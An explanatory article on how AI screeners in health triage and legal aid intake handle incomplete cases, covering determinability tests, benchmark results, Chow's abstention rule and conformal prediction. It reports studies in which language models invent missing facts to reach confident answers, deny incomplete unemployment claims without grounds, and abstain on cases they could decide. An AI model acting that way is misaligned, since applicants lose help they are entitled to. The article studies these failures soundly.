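# Should an AI Screener Abstain, Ask or Reject When Case Information Is Incomplete?

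## What an AI screener decides and how a case can be incomplete

An AI screener makes the first decision on whether a person's request for help goes forward, and how urgently. A health service may use one to direct patients to a doctor or a pharmacist, a legal aid program to identify the callers it can serve, and a benefits office to sort claims before an official reads them. The applicant is the person whose case the system screens. The screener applies a screening rule, such as a list of eligibility criteria, to the information it has about the case. Cases are often incomplete, meaning that the available information does not cover everything the screening rule refers to. The organisation that runs the screener has to choose what the system does with such a case: decide anyway, hold back, hand it to a person, ask a question, or turn the applicant away.

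Large public services now face this choice in practice. NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, describes a triage tool in the NHS App that adapts its questions to the patient's answers. The tool directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians who set the priority. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. Another product, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, already lets over a million patients book appointments through the app, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026).

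The public evidence for the new tool is one figure from one practice in Sussex, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone. *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, an article in the GPs' trade paper Pulse, points out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, or whether demand had just moved from the telephone to the app. The figure also does not measure whether patients went to the right place.

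Legal aid programs are moving the same way on smaller budgets. Legal Aid of North Carolina (2026), which receives roughly 300,000 helpline calls a year, opened an online portal called JusticeHub in January. Applicants can use it to see quickly whether they may qualify, and an AI assistant named LIA helps them through intake. Attorney at Law Magazine's *Legal Aid Launches JusticeHub* reports that until recently only a third of callers reached a live person. For *Innovating for Access*, Behnke (2026) interviewed legal aid staff, vendors and other experts in late 2025 and found that some organisations were already using or building AI tools for intake, while others were unsure where to start.

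### Passing the screen is not getting the help

An applicant who passes a screen usually gets an interview or an examination. A patient sent to a GP by the NHS tool gets an appointment, but the GP still has to find out what is wrong and whether to treat it. In legal aid, the rules explicitly separate screening from the decision to provide help. The Legal Services Corporation, in *Financial Eligibility* (2005), told the American programs it funds that an applicant's financial eligibility is "merely a threshold question". Whether an eligible person then gets a lawyer depends on the program's priorities and resources.

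Under the City of St. Louis' *Housing Eviction Law Program*, a legal aid organisation first confirms that a tenant is eligible, then assesses the case to set the level of service, from advice to representation in court. In North Carolina, staff review each application that comes through JusticeHub, and many eligible people can expect less than full representation, such as a referral, a self-help session with an attorney or brief advice.

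Because a second decision follows, the screener needs to establish only that a case deserves a closer look, which is a lower standard than the final decision requires. The interviewer will probably notice if the screener sends forward someone who does not qualify, but no one at a later stage will review the case of a qualified person it turns away.

Interviews take staff time. One intake worker in North Carolina can review about 75 to 100 online applications a day, so a screener that sent everyone forward would recreate the queue it was meant to shorten.

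Some screeners do not issue a formal refusal. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* describes how the tenant screening tool in Missouri only predicts what the legal aid program will tell applicants, who can still phone the program. NHS patients can likewise still reach a GP practice in the existing ways. Mistakes are then less harmful, but a person who reads "you probably do not qualify" may never make the call. Many legal aid programs keep their intake rules private, partly because they worry that people will wrongly screen themselves out.

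### A tenant who has until Friday

Suppose a tenant opens a legal aid program's website and writes only, "My landlord says I have to be out by Friday." The tenant does not say whether there are court papers, what the household earns, or where the home is.

An experienced intake worker would want all three facts. The court papers help show how far the eviction has gone. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a prototype for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California that asks tenants whether they have received papers from an eviction lawsuit or only a notice from the landlord to pay or leave. "Out by Friday" could refer to either, or to a landlord who has only made a threat.

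Household income matters because federal funding comes with an income ceiling. *Income Level for Individuals Eligible for Assistance* (Legal Services Corporation, 2026) sets it at 125% of the federal poverty guidelines, which in most of the country is $34,150 a year for a household of three and $41,250 for a household of four. A couple with a household income of $38,000 is therefore above the ceiling with one child but below it with two. The family of three may still qualify, because programs can adopt exceptions for applicants above the ceiling. To assess income, a screener needs to know the household's earnings, its size and sometimes the grounds for an exception.

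The home's location alone can decide a case. The City of St. Louis' *Request Assistance from the Housing Eviction Law Program (HELP-STL)* restricts the program to renters who live in the city, so a tenant a few streets outside the boundary has to seek help elsewhere.

### What the screener can do, and how it can go wrong

The screener has five possible actions. The table defines them and follows each one through to the tenant.

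| Action | What the screener does | What the tenant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Sends the case forward | An interview with legal aid staff |
| Reject | Turns the applicant away | No interview, perhaps a referral to another organisation |
| Abstain | Makes no decision on the case | Nothing, until someone specifies what happens next |
| Defer | Abstains and passes the case to a named person or team who will decide it | A place in that person's queue |
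| Ask | Requests a further fact from the applicant or a record before deciding | A question to answer, if the program has to put it to the tenant |

A screener that abstains only declines to decide, whereas deferring means passing the case to a person who has the time and authority to decide it. If the screener abstains and nobody opens the case before Friday, the tenant is no better off than after a refusal. Deferring or asking the tenant a question can also fail, because the reviewer may be ill or the tenant may miss the question. Every deferral and every question therefore needs a fallback, which is a rule for what happens to the case if the review isn't done in time or the tenant doesn't answer.

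Rejection can also mean two different things. The screener may turn the tenant away because of a known fact, such as an address outside the service area, or because the tenant did not give an address. The second is default rejection, which means turning an applicant away because the case is incomplete. A tenant rejected by default has not failed any eligibility test, but may receive the same letter as one who has.

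In machine learning, a model with a "reject option" is one that can abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function that returns, for each input, either a prediction or a special symbol that stands for no prediction. The model rejects its own prediction and leaves the applicant's claim undecided. If an engineer reports that a screener "rejected" 200 of 1,000 tenants, the engineer may mean that 200 cases are waiting for a human decision, while the program's director understands that 200 people have lost their chance of a lawyer. Anyone who buys or audits a screener should ask which of the two a reported rejection rate describes.

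A wrong denial, or false negative, turns away someone who qualifies or needs help. A wrong acceptance, or false positive, sends forward someone who does not qualify or need help. In medicine, undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. For the tenant, a wrong denial could mean facing the landlord alone on Friday. A wrong acceptance would use up one of the program's interviews and some time the tenant might have spent finding help elsewhere.

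### Four ways a case defeats a screener

The tenant's message lacks facts, which is how people usually picture an incomplete case. But a screener can also be unable to decide when it has every fact, or when it cannot use the message it receives. These situations look alike from the outside because the system has no sound basis for a decision in any of them, yet they call for different actions.

**A fact is missing.** Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, give an example from legal referral. A person writes that they hurt their knee and may have torn something. On that description the case belongs with personal injury lawyers, but if the injury happened while the person was stocking shelves at a part-time job, it belongs with workers' compensation. The applicant knows where the injury happened but had no reason to think it mattered, so asking is the natural remedy.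 The regulations that FindLaw reproduces also require federally funded programs to make "reasonable inquiry" into an applicant's income and assets. Deferring can work too, though the person who receives the case will usually have to ask the same question, and abstaining alone does not obtain the missing fact.

**The facts are known, but the rule doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself.** A legal aid program in Missouri accepted tenants at risk of eviction, but its rules did not settle whether that included people who had already been evicted. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) reports this ambiguity, which emerged during tests of language models. Asking an evicted tenant more questions would not resolve it. The screener should defer to someone with the authority to interpret the rule, because a colleague who only rereads the same text can't settle the case either.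 *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on hospital incident reports, likewise holds that the model should ask when a fact is missing and escalate when the policy gives no answer.

The line between missing evidence and an unclear criterion is not always sharp. A housing program might accept repair cases only if the problem is "severe". A photograph of a broken door helps to decide that, but at some point more photographs won't help, and someone has to define "severe".

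**The input is unlike anything the system was built for.** One of the first people Steenhuis or Harvey interviewed as a new attorney swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. Her claim could have been taken for a joke or a problem outside the law, but the attorney kept asking questions and learned that a housemate was making violent threats. The woman got a restraining order.

Questions helped in that interview, but the attorney first had to recognise that there might be something to ask about. An automated screener is weakest at this because models learned from data often fail on inputs far from their training examples. Machine-learning researchers call abstaining on such inputs novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection, by contrast, is abstaining when the model cannot recover the right answer from the features it has. An open question about what happened is still worth trying. The screener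 should not turn someone away because their message is strange, and if the answer is no clearer than the first message, the case should go to a person. The prototype in San Bernardino similarly marks any case the software is unsure about for human review instead of issuing a denial.

**The input is unreadable or contradicts itself.** A tenant may upload a photo of the landlord's notice in which the date is too blurred to read. Or the tenant may enter an income of $1,900 a month on one screen and $1,900 a week on another. The monthly figure comes to $22,800 a year, below the 2026 federal ceiling of $27,050 for a household of two. The weekly figure comes to $98,800, above even the range in which programs can make exceptions. This case is risky because the information is present in a sense, so a screener could silently pick one of the two figures and make a confident decision based on a typing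 error.

Here too the screener should ask a question, but a specific one that shows the applicant the conflict or requests a clearer copy. Human staff already work this way. The legal aid program NLSP, for example, instructs its staff to verify an applicant's financial details when they have substantial reason to doubt them. If the second answer is no better, or the applicant has no clearer copy, the screener should defer to someone who can call the tenant or look up the court record.

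A single case can pass through several of these conditions in a day. When the screener asks about court papers, the tenant may send a photograph too dark to read. A better photograph may show that a court has already ruled for the landlord, but the program's rule mentions only tenants "at risk of eviction" and doesn't make clear whether this tenant still qualifies. The screener was right to ask for the papers and then for a better photograph, but a third question to the tenant wouldn't clarify the rule and would only use up the tenant's time before Friday.

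## Missing facts that change the decision and missing facts that do not

An incomplete case does not always need more information. If a tenant lives outside the area a legal aid program serves, the program will turn the tenant away whatever the household earns, so asking about income wastes time. Before a screener asks, defers or abstains, it should check whether the missing fact could change the decision.

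A missing fact is decisive if its possible values would lead to different decisions. A case is determinable if every possible value of the missing facts leads to the same decision. A screener can decide such a case without the missing facts.

When a rule adds up points, two sums show whether the missing facts can change the decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines them for clinical scoring systems. S_min is the total if every missing item takes its lowest value, and S_max is the total if every missing item takes its highest. Let T be the threshold for a positive decision. If S_min is at least T, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing facts are. If S_max is below T, the patient cannot meet it. If S_min is below T and S_max is at least T, the answer depends on the missing facts and the case is undeterminable.

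### Three patients with gaps in their records

CHADS2 is a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. It gives 1 point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

| Patient | What the record leaves out | S_min | S_max | Result at T = 2 |
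|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 65 with an earlier stroke | Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes | 2 | 5 | High risk |
| Woman of 60 with no heart failure, diabetes or earlier stroke | High blood pressure | 0 | 1 | Not high risk |
| Man of 70 with high blood pressure, no heart failure or earlier stroke | Diabetes | 1 | 2 | Undeterminable |

The 65-year-old man's record has the most blanks, but his stroke alone reaches the threshold. Only one fact is missing for the 70-year-old man, but the decision depends on it. The number of blanks on a form is therefore a poor guide to whether a screener can decide, and a system that holds back every case with an empty field would delay the 65-year-old's case unnecessarily.

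Whether a case can be decided also depends on the question. *A case-based approach to implementing guidelines for stroke prevention* divides the scores into low risk (0), moderate risk (1) and high risk (2 or more). The woman of 60 is certainly not at high risk, but nobody can tell whether her risk is low or moderate without knowing about her blood pressure. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* describes classifiers that return all the classes still possible, which here would be "low or moderate".

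The test takes the scoring rule as given, so a determinable case can still end in a bad decision. For example, patients with a low-risk CHADS2 score still have a 2.2% annual risk of stroke, according to *A case-based approach to implementing guidelines for stroke prevention*.

### The same test in legal intake

Eligibility rules usually require an applicant to meet every condition on a list. The test still works if each satisfied condition counts as one point and T is the number of conditions. Suppose a simplified rule requires a home in the city and an income under the ceiling, so T is 2. If a tenant lives outside the city and has not given an income, S_min is 0 and S_max is 1. Because S_max is below T, the screener can reject the case on the address alone, and this is not a default rejection. If the tenant instead lives in the city, S_min is 1 and S_max is 2, so the missing income decides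 the case.

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) applies the same logic to South Korea's rules on paying for cancer drugs. One failed condition makes a case ineligible, even if other information is missing. If no condition is known to fail but the file lacks the information to assess one of them, the case is undeterminable.

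Rules of this kind accept a case only if it meets every condition, so one failed condition is enough to reject it. A screener that decides all determinable cases by itself can therefore reject an incomplete case but never accept one. A qualified tenant could then lose the interview because of a mistyped postcode.

The test also has to cover the whole rule, including its exceptions. If income is above the federal ceiling, the screener cannot decide the case until it has established whether an exception applies. But partial information can be enough. A household of at least three with an income of $30,000 is under the 2026 ceiling in most of the country. The ceiling rises with household size, so counting a fourth person would not change the result.

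Some screeners use a decision tree, which checks facts in a fixed order. If the tree starts with income and the income is missing, a simple program stops there, even if the address, checked later, would decide the case regardless of income. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) replaces the tree with a minimal logical formula. It proves that the formula gives a decision on an incomplete case if and only if the original tree would reach that decision whatever the missing facts turned out to be.

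To judge whether a missing fact matters, the screener must first know that it is missing, and records often leave that unclear. If a patient's file does not mention diabetes, the patient may not have it, or whoever wrote the file may not have asked. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) argues that the lack of a mention justifies a "no" only if the record completely covers what the question asks about. A full list of a patient's diagnoses might meet that standard, but a short referral letter about palpitations would not. In the paper's tests, language models from three families often treated partial records as if they were complete.

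### How language models handle the gaps

ClinDet-Bench tests whether language models can tell when a case contains enough information to determine the answer. Watanabe and colleagues chose 16 widely used scoring systems with clear thresholds. A physician with ten years' experience wrote and checked 94 cases, of which 32 were complete, 30 incomplete but determinable, and 32 undeterminable. The models had to answer each case with "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine".

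To separate faulty reasoning from unfamiliarity with the scoring systems, the researchers first asked each of eight models to explain every system, then tested it only on those it had explained correctly (88% on average). They used three prompts. The base prompt asked only for a judgement, and another told the model to think step by step. The "safe" prompt added a warning that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for mistakes, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure.

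On complete cases, every model's accuracy was at least 0.93 under every prompt. On undeterminable cases, accuracy under the base prompt ranged from 0.11 for GPT-5.2 to 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer in 25 of the 28 undeterminable cases it was given. The table shows the total number of correct answers across all eight models, calculated from the published accuracy rates and case counts.

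| Prompt | Complete | Incomplete but determinable | Undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 221 of 226 (98%) | 190 of 214 (89%) | 100 of 226 (44%) |
| Step by step | 224 of 226 (99%) | 193 of 214 (90%) | 124 of 226 (55%) |
| Safe | 223 of 226 (99%) | 185 of 214 (86%) | 144 of 226 (64%) |

The physician then classified the 125 wrong answers given under the step-by-step prompt, where the models had written out their reasoning. In 102 of them, the model filled in a plausible value for a missing item and based its decision on that value. In 18, the model abstained or chose the more severe result because information was missing. The other five were errors of other kinds.

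Gemini 3 Pro filled in missing facts for a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis. The Glasgow-Imrie score counts eight warning signs, and three or more indicate severe disease. Four were absent in this patient and the case description did not mention the other four, so his score could be anything from 0 to 4. The model wrote that he would need three abnormal results among the four missing ones, cited the normal results so far, and answered "Not met".

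GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the Apgar score, which rates the condition of newborns. The four known items added up to 7, already in the normal range, and the missing item could only add to the total. GPT-5.2 calculated the points correctly but abstained because the total was incomplete.

When a screener fills in a likely value, which statisticians call imputation, the guess is usually right, but the errors all fall on the same people. Suppose one in five men like the 70-year-old has diabetes. A screener that assumes "no diabetes" will be right about 80 of every 100 such men and will miss all 20 who are at high risk. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) proposes averaging the prediction over the values the missing fact could take. For this patient, that would give a 20% chance of being at high risk, which someone can act on.

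Filling in missing facts can favour the applicant or hurt them. It accounted for 196 of 235 errors in the Korean drug cases, where Seo and colleagues found that the models nearly always guessed in the patient's favour. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Colorado unemployment claims. The model denied 94 of 139 incomplete claims, although none contained a disqualifying fact. An organisation cannot assume from either result which way a screener will guess when applying the organisation's own rules.

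ClinDet-Bench is small and its cases are synthetic. All eight models tested predate 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models. Watanabe and colleagues did not test clinicians, reasoning that a person could in theory get every case right.

### Why telling a model to be careful is not enough

In ClinDet-Bench, models that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, the Spearman rank correlation between the two accuracies was −0.45, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models adjust how often they abstain overall and do not work out which cases call for abstention.

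A general warning about missing facts gives the model no method for checking whether a gap matters, and the easiest way to comply is to abstain more often. The model then gets more of the undeterminable cases right but withholds decisions it could have made. With Llama 4 Maverick, the safe prompt raised accuracy on undeterminable cases from 0.64 to 0.86 and lowered it on determinable ones from 0.81 to 0.62. Afane and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave GPT 5.2 detailed instructions to hold back if facts were missing. Its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.90 on incomplete claims and fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on complete ones.

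The combined counts suggest that caution in ClinDet-Bench led to the loss of fewer correct decisions than the correlation implies. Compared with the base prompt, the safe prompt produced 44 more correct abstentions and only five fewer correct decisions on determinable cases. Much of the correlation reflects differences between models under the same prompt, since some abstain readily and others hardly ever do. But the benchmark contains about as many undeterminable cases as determinable ones, and a real caseload may not. At these rates, the safe prompt would cause more errors than it prevented in a service with more than about eight determinable cases for each undeterminable one. Even with that prompt, the models together decided 82 of the 226 undeterminable cases.

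More specific instructions can do better. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the supplied material did not cover. Adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material cut this to zero. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved almost as much but then withheld answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover. But that task only requires a model to notice that a fact is missing. To judge whether a case is determinable, a model must also try out the values the fact could take.

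For a rule with clear points or conditions, a language model can mark each item as "yes", "no" or "unknown", and ordinary software can then compute S_min and S_max. The remaining risk is that the model marks an unknown item as "no".

### When certainty is too much to ask

Many rules do not use points. Afane and colleagues describe a claimant who quit after the employer cut the hourly rate from $35 to $25. Eligibility depends partly on whether the cut was "unreasonable". Under Colorado's guidance, officials are to consider the employer's finances, the state of the economy, whether the cut targeted one person and whether similar workers accepted it. The guidance sets no weights or threshold, so there is no S_min or S_max. An official can still judge whether any realistic answer about the employer's finances would change the result, but two officials may disagree.

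Even where a score exists, requiring certainty can go too far. The answer "Not met" for the pancreatitis patient was wrong because three abnormal results were possible, however unlikely. If every such possibility counted, almost nothing would be determinable, since the record of a stroke might belong to another patient and the tenant's address might be out of date. ClinDet-Bench avoids this problem because its cases state every known fact unambiguously, unlike real applicants and records.

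*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) describes a less rigid measure, the same-decision probability, which is the chance that a decision would stand if the missing facts became known. To compute it, one adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of missing values that would leave the decision unchanged. In a determinable case, the same-decision probability is 100%. For the man of 70, the decision "not high risk" has a same-decision probability of 80% if one in five such men has diabetes.

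The chance that a decision will stand once the missing facts are known is different from how confident a system is now. In one example, an alarm goes off when the probability of an intrusion passes 55%. Positive readings from two weak sensors put the probability at 60%, and positive readings from two stronger ones put it at 74%, so either pair triggers the alarm. If only the weak sensors have been read, the decision has a 47% chance of changing once the strong ones are read, but if the strong sensors have been read, the weak ones cannot reverse it. A decision made with higher confidence can also be less likely to stand. In another example with a 50% threshold, a decision made at 77.5% confidence had a 78.1% chance of standing, while one made at 59.9% was certain to stand.

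The probabilities usually come from earlier cases, and the result can depend heavily on them. If each of the pancreatitis patient's four missing results had an independent 10% chance of being abnormal, at least three would be abnormal in about one such patient in 270. At 30% each, it would be one in 12. The risk would be higher if abnormal results tend to occur together, as signs of the same illness often do. Whether one in 270 is rare enough to decide without the blood tests depends on how much harm a missed case of severe pancreatitis would do and on the consequences of waiting for the results.

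## Abstaining and the cost of a wrong denial

To choose whether to decide a case or abstain, a screener has to combine the chance that the applicant qualifies with the harm each mistake would do. The standard method goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on pattern recognition. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is to abstain whenever the expected loss from deciding is at least as large as the loss from abstaining.

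Let p be the probability that the applicant qualifies, given everything the screener knows. Let C_den be the cost of a wrong denial, C_acc the cost of a wrong acceptance and d the cost of abstaining. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting does harm only if the applicant does not qualify, and rejecting only if the applicant does, so the expected costs are:

- Accept: (1 − p) × C_acc
- Reject: p × C_den
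- Abstain: d

Rejecting has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p × C_den < d, which means p < d / C_den. Accepting has a lower expected loss than abstaining when (1 − p) × C_acc < d, which means p > 1 − d / C_acc. Abstaining has the lowest expected loss when p falls between these two thresholds, in the abstention band.

The band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires d < (C_den × C_acc) / (C_den + C_acc). If abstaining costs more than this, or is impossible, the screener should accept when p > C_acc / (C_acc + C_den) and reject otherwise. If both mistakes cost 1, abstaining has to cost less than 0.5, because deciding by coin toss has an average cost of 0.5.

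### The tenant's case in numbers

Suppose the screener estimates a 30% chance that the tenant who has until Friday qualifies. Let a wasted interview count as a loss of 1, wrongly turning the tenant away as a loss of 20, and abstaining as a loss of 0.5. The figures are invented, but they show how unequal losses move the thresholds. The table gives the expected loss of each action for this tenant and four others.

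| Chance of qualifying | Accept | Reject | Abstain | Cheapest action | Cheapest if abstaining is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Reject | Reject |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Abstain | Reject |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Abstain | Accept |
| 30% | 0.70 | 6.00 | 0.50 | Abstain | Accept |
| 60% | 0.40 | 12.00 | 0.50 | Accept | Accept |

Rejection is justified only when p is below 0.5 / 20, or 0.025. Acceptance has the lowest expected loss once p passes 0.5. If the program has nobody to review cases, the screener should accept whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a tenant should get an interview even if the odds are almost 20 to one against.

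For 1,000 tenants like this one, abstaining would cost 500, accepting 700 and rejecting 6,000. Accepting is only slightly worse than abstaining, so a program without a working review queue loses little by sending these tenants forward. Abstaining costs 0.5 per tenant only if someone decides the case before Friday. Otherwise it costs 6, the same as rejecting.

With these figures, abstaining can be the best choice only if d is below 20/21, or about 0.95. However high the cost of a wrong denial, this limit stays below the cost of a wrong acceptance, because the screener can always avoid a wrong denial by accepting. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates that when a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 50, a system does better without human review once a review costs more than 4.35. But accepting every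 doubtful case would cost less than reviewing it at 4.35, since a wrong acceptance costs only 1. A program should therefore compare a review queue with accepting the doubtful cases, as well as with the screener's own guesses. Reviews become more worthwhile when interviews are so scarce that a wasted one displaces another applicant, because this raises C_acc.

### Two reasons to abstain

Chow's rule makes a screener abstain when p falls in the middle range. This is called ambiguity rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two situations in which this uncertainty persists even with more training data. The model may be too simple for the real pattern, or the available facts may fit both answers. The tenant who has not stated an income is an example of the second. A model trained on a million earlier tenants might still put this tenant's chance of qualifying at 30%, because 30% of people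 who write such a message qualify.

Chow's rule does not provide for novelty rejection, because it relies on p, which is unreliable for novel inputs. A model could have given the woman with the voodoo doll an estimate of 1%, and under the tenant example's costs, a screener following Chow's rule would then turn her away. Common models such as logistic regression and standard neural networks learn how facts relate to outcomes, but not how common each combination of facts is. They can therefore give a confident answer to a message unlike anything in their training data.

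A screener that uses such a model needs a separate check for novelty, such as measuring how far a new case is from the nearest past cases. This check can run before the model and hold back unusual cases whatever p would have been. The screener can easily combine it with Chow's rule by abstaining if a case fails either test. It should record which test the case failed, since ambiguous and novel cases may need different follow-up.

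### How many cases the screener decides

Coverage is the share of cases that the screener decides by itself. A screener can usually reduce its error rate by deciding only the easiest cases, so the error rate means little without the coverage. Researchers use an accuracy-reject curve to show how accurate the remaining decisions are as the screener abstains more often.

The curve still treats all errors alike. Suppose one screener decides 600 of 1,000 cases and makes 12 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. Another decides 900 and makes 27 mistakes, an error rate of 3%. If the first screener's mistakes are all wrong denials and the second's are all wrong acceptances, then using the costs from the tenant example, the first has a total cost of 440 (240 for mistakes and 200 for abstentions) and the second has a total cost of 77 (27 for mistakes and 50 for abstentions). A buyer who sees only accuracy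 and coverage could not tell that the second screener has the lower total cost.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Chow's rule depends on p being right. Conformal prediction lets a system abstain with a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. The organisation first picks an error level, say 10%, and sets aside past cases whose correct answers it knows. It gives each case a score for how badly the model's estimate fitted the correct answer, such as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. It then finds the cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new applicant, the system tries both "qualifies" and "does not qualify" and keeps every answer whose score is within the cut-off.

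The result is a set with one answer, both answers or none. Over many cases, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct answer, provided that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. Researchers in this field call that percentage "coverage", but "hit rate" is a clearer name because the percentage doesn't measure the share of cases a screener decides.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a screener that can abstain. The screener decides when the set holds one answer. It abstains when the set holds both answers (ambiguity rejection) or is empty (novelty rejection).

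The guarantee covers the sets, however, and a set with both answers is always correct. The mistakes that the guarantee allows therefore fall on the cases with one answer or none. For an error level ε, the error rate among the cases the screener decides is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one answer.

Suppose the error level is 10%, no sets are empty and 40% of sets contain one answer. The screener will be wrong in 10/40, or 25%, of the cases it decides. A vendor could still truthfully advertise a 90% guarantee. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used conflicting formulas for this error rate. Their own formula also gives an estimate before anyone knows the correct answers. With 1,000 new cases, an error level of 5%, 10 empty sets and 600 sets with one answer, the estimate is (50 − 10)/600, or about 6.7%.

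An average hit rate can also hide a system's failure on the people a program is meant to serve. If 50 of 1,000 applicants qualify, a system can miss the correct answer for all 50 and still meet a 90% target. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested seven types of model on 15 datasets in which one class was less common than the other. With a 90% target, standard conformal prediction included the correct answer for only 30.5% of rare-class cases on average. On data about truck parts, where 1.7% of cases were failures, the rate for some models was below 1%.

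Mondrian conformal prediction, which sets a separate cut-off for each answer, raised the average for the rare class to 92.2%, but it also raised the abstention rate from 12.5% to 38.3%. Singh and colleagues report cost savings from a version that abstains more, but the size of the savings is unclear because they give the cost of the same comparison rule as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another.

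Missing facts cause a similar problem, because a system can reach its target on average but fall short for patients whose records lack a particular measurement. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that predict deaths in intensive care. One of its two datasets held 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. The researchers chose a measurement that some hospitals recorded far more often than others, then set one cut-off for patients who had it and another for patients who did not. In all six combinations of dataset and model, this brought the worse-served group closer to the target, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

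Within individual hospitals, the improvement shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. Combining results from many hospitals can allow a shortfall in one to cancel an excess in another. A legal aid office that buys a screener should therefore ask for results from offices like its own, since a good national average may hide poor local performance.

A guarantee for every combination of missing facts would be better still, but a form with ten optional fields has 1,024 such combinations, and many would have few or no past cases. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) notes that enforcing an exact guarantee for all of them can make the sets uninformative. For a yes-or-no decision, an uninformative set contains both answers, so the screener would abstain on nearly everyone with an unusual combination of missing facts.

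Newer methods are designed to avoid this. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill the gaps in past cases with several plausible values and reweight those cases. They prove a guarantee for each combination of missing information, whatever the reason for the gaps, and report much narrower ranges than earlier methods. They report this gain for numerical predictions, so it may not carry over to eligibility decisions.

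The reason for a gap matters because people rarely leave out facts at random. A tenant paid in cash may skip the income question because the answer changes every week. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves its guarantee for each combination only for gaps unrelated to the person's circumstances, although it also held in simulations with other kinds of gap.

Conformal prediction also leaves open which error level to choose, and a 90% target has no particular connection to the harm of a wrong denial. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how cut-offs relate to costs when the model's probabilities are exact. The system then keeps each answer whose probability reaches a set minimum, which can differ between the two answers. For the tenant, Chow's thresholds mean keeping "qualifies" at a probability of 2.5% or more and "does not qualify" at 50% or more. If the two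 minimums add up to 100%, the abstention band disappears, and the ordinary threshold of 1/21 is one possible result. An organisation that knows its costs can use them to choose the cut-offs.

### When the probability is wrong

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 30% of the tenants to whom it gives a 30% chance of qualifying should qualify. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best balance of errors and abstentions only when the probabilities are correct. The paper proposes using separate thresholds for different classes when the probabilities contain errors.

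Missing facts can break calibration even in a model that works perfectly on complete cases. The usual shortcut is to fill each gap with the average value. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, explain why this gives wrong probabilities in logistic regression. The model adds up the evidence as log-odds, then converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Because of the curve, filling in averages gives the probability for an average person, which differs from the average probability across all the people the applicant might be.

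Suppose a tenant's income is missing and the model fills in the average, which gives log-odds of −4, or a probability of 1.8%. Suppose also that uncertainty about the income gives the log-odds a standard deviation of 3. If the missing value follows a bell curve, dividing the log-odds by √(1 + (π/8) × 3²), or about 2.13, approximates the correct figure well. The result is −1.88, or a probability of about 13%. The tenant example's rule rejects at 1.8% and abstains at 13%, so this tenant would lose the chance of an interview only because the model filled in the average.

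The correction always moves the probability towards 50%, and moves it further the more the missing facts matter. Filling in averages therefore makes a model overconfident. This is most dangerous when p is low, because a small error can then turn an abstention into a rejection.

Muller and colleagues examine a remedy called pattern-by-pattern prediction, which fits a separate model for each combination of missing facts. A tenant without a stated income is then compared only with earlier tenants who also left it out. They prove that the method's probabilities are close to the best possible if the data for each combination follow a bell-shaped distribution, even when the reason for a gap depends on the missing value. The method needs many cases for each combination, but they found that real gaps often concentrate in a few combinations. In their tests, a slower method that repeatedly predicts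 the missing values from the known ones performed best.

Even the theoretical result allows an error of up to about 3.6 percentage points. An error that large would hardly matter for a tenant at 30%, but it is larger than the entire 0–2.5% range in which rejection is justified.

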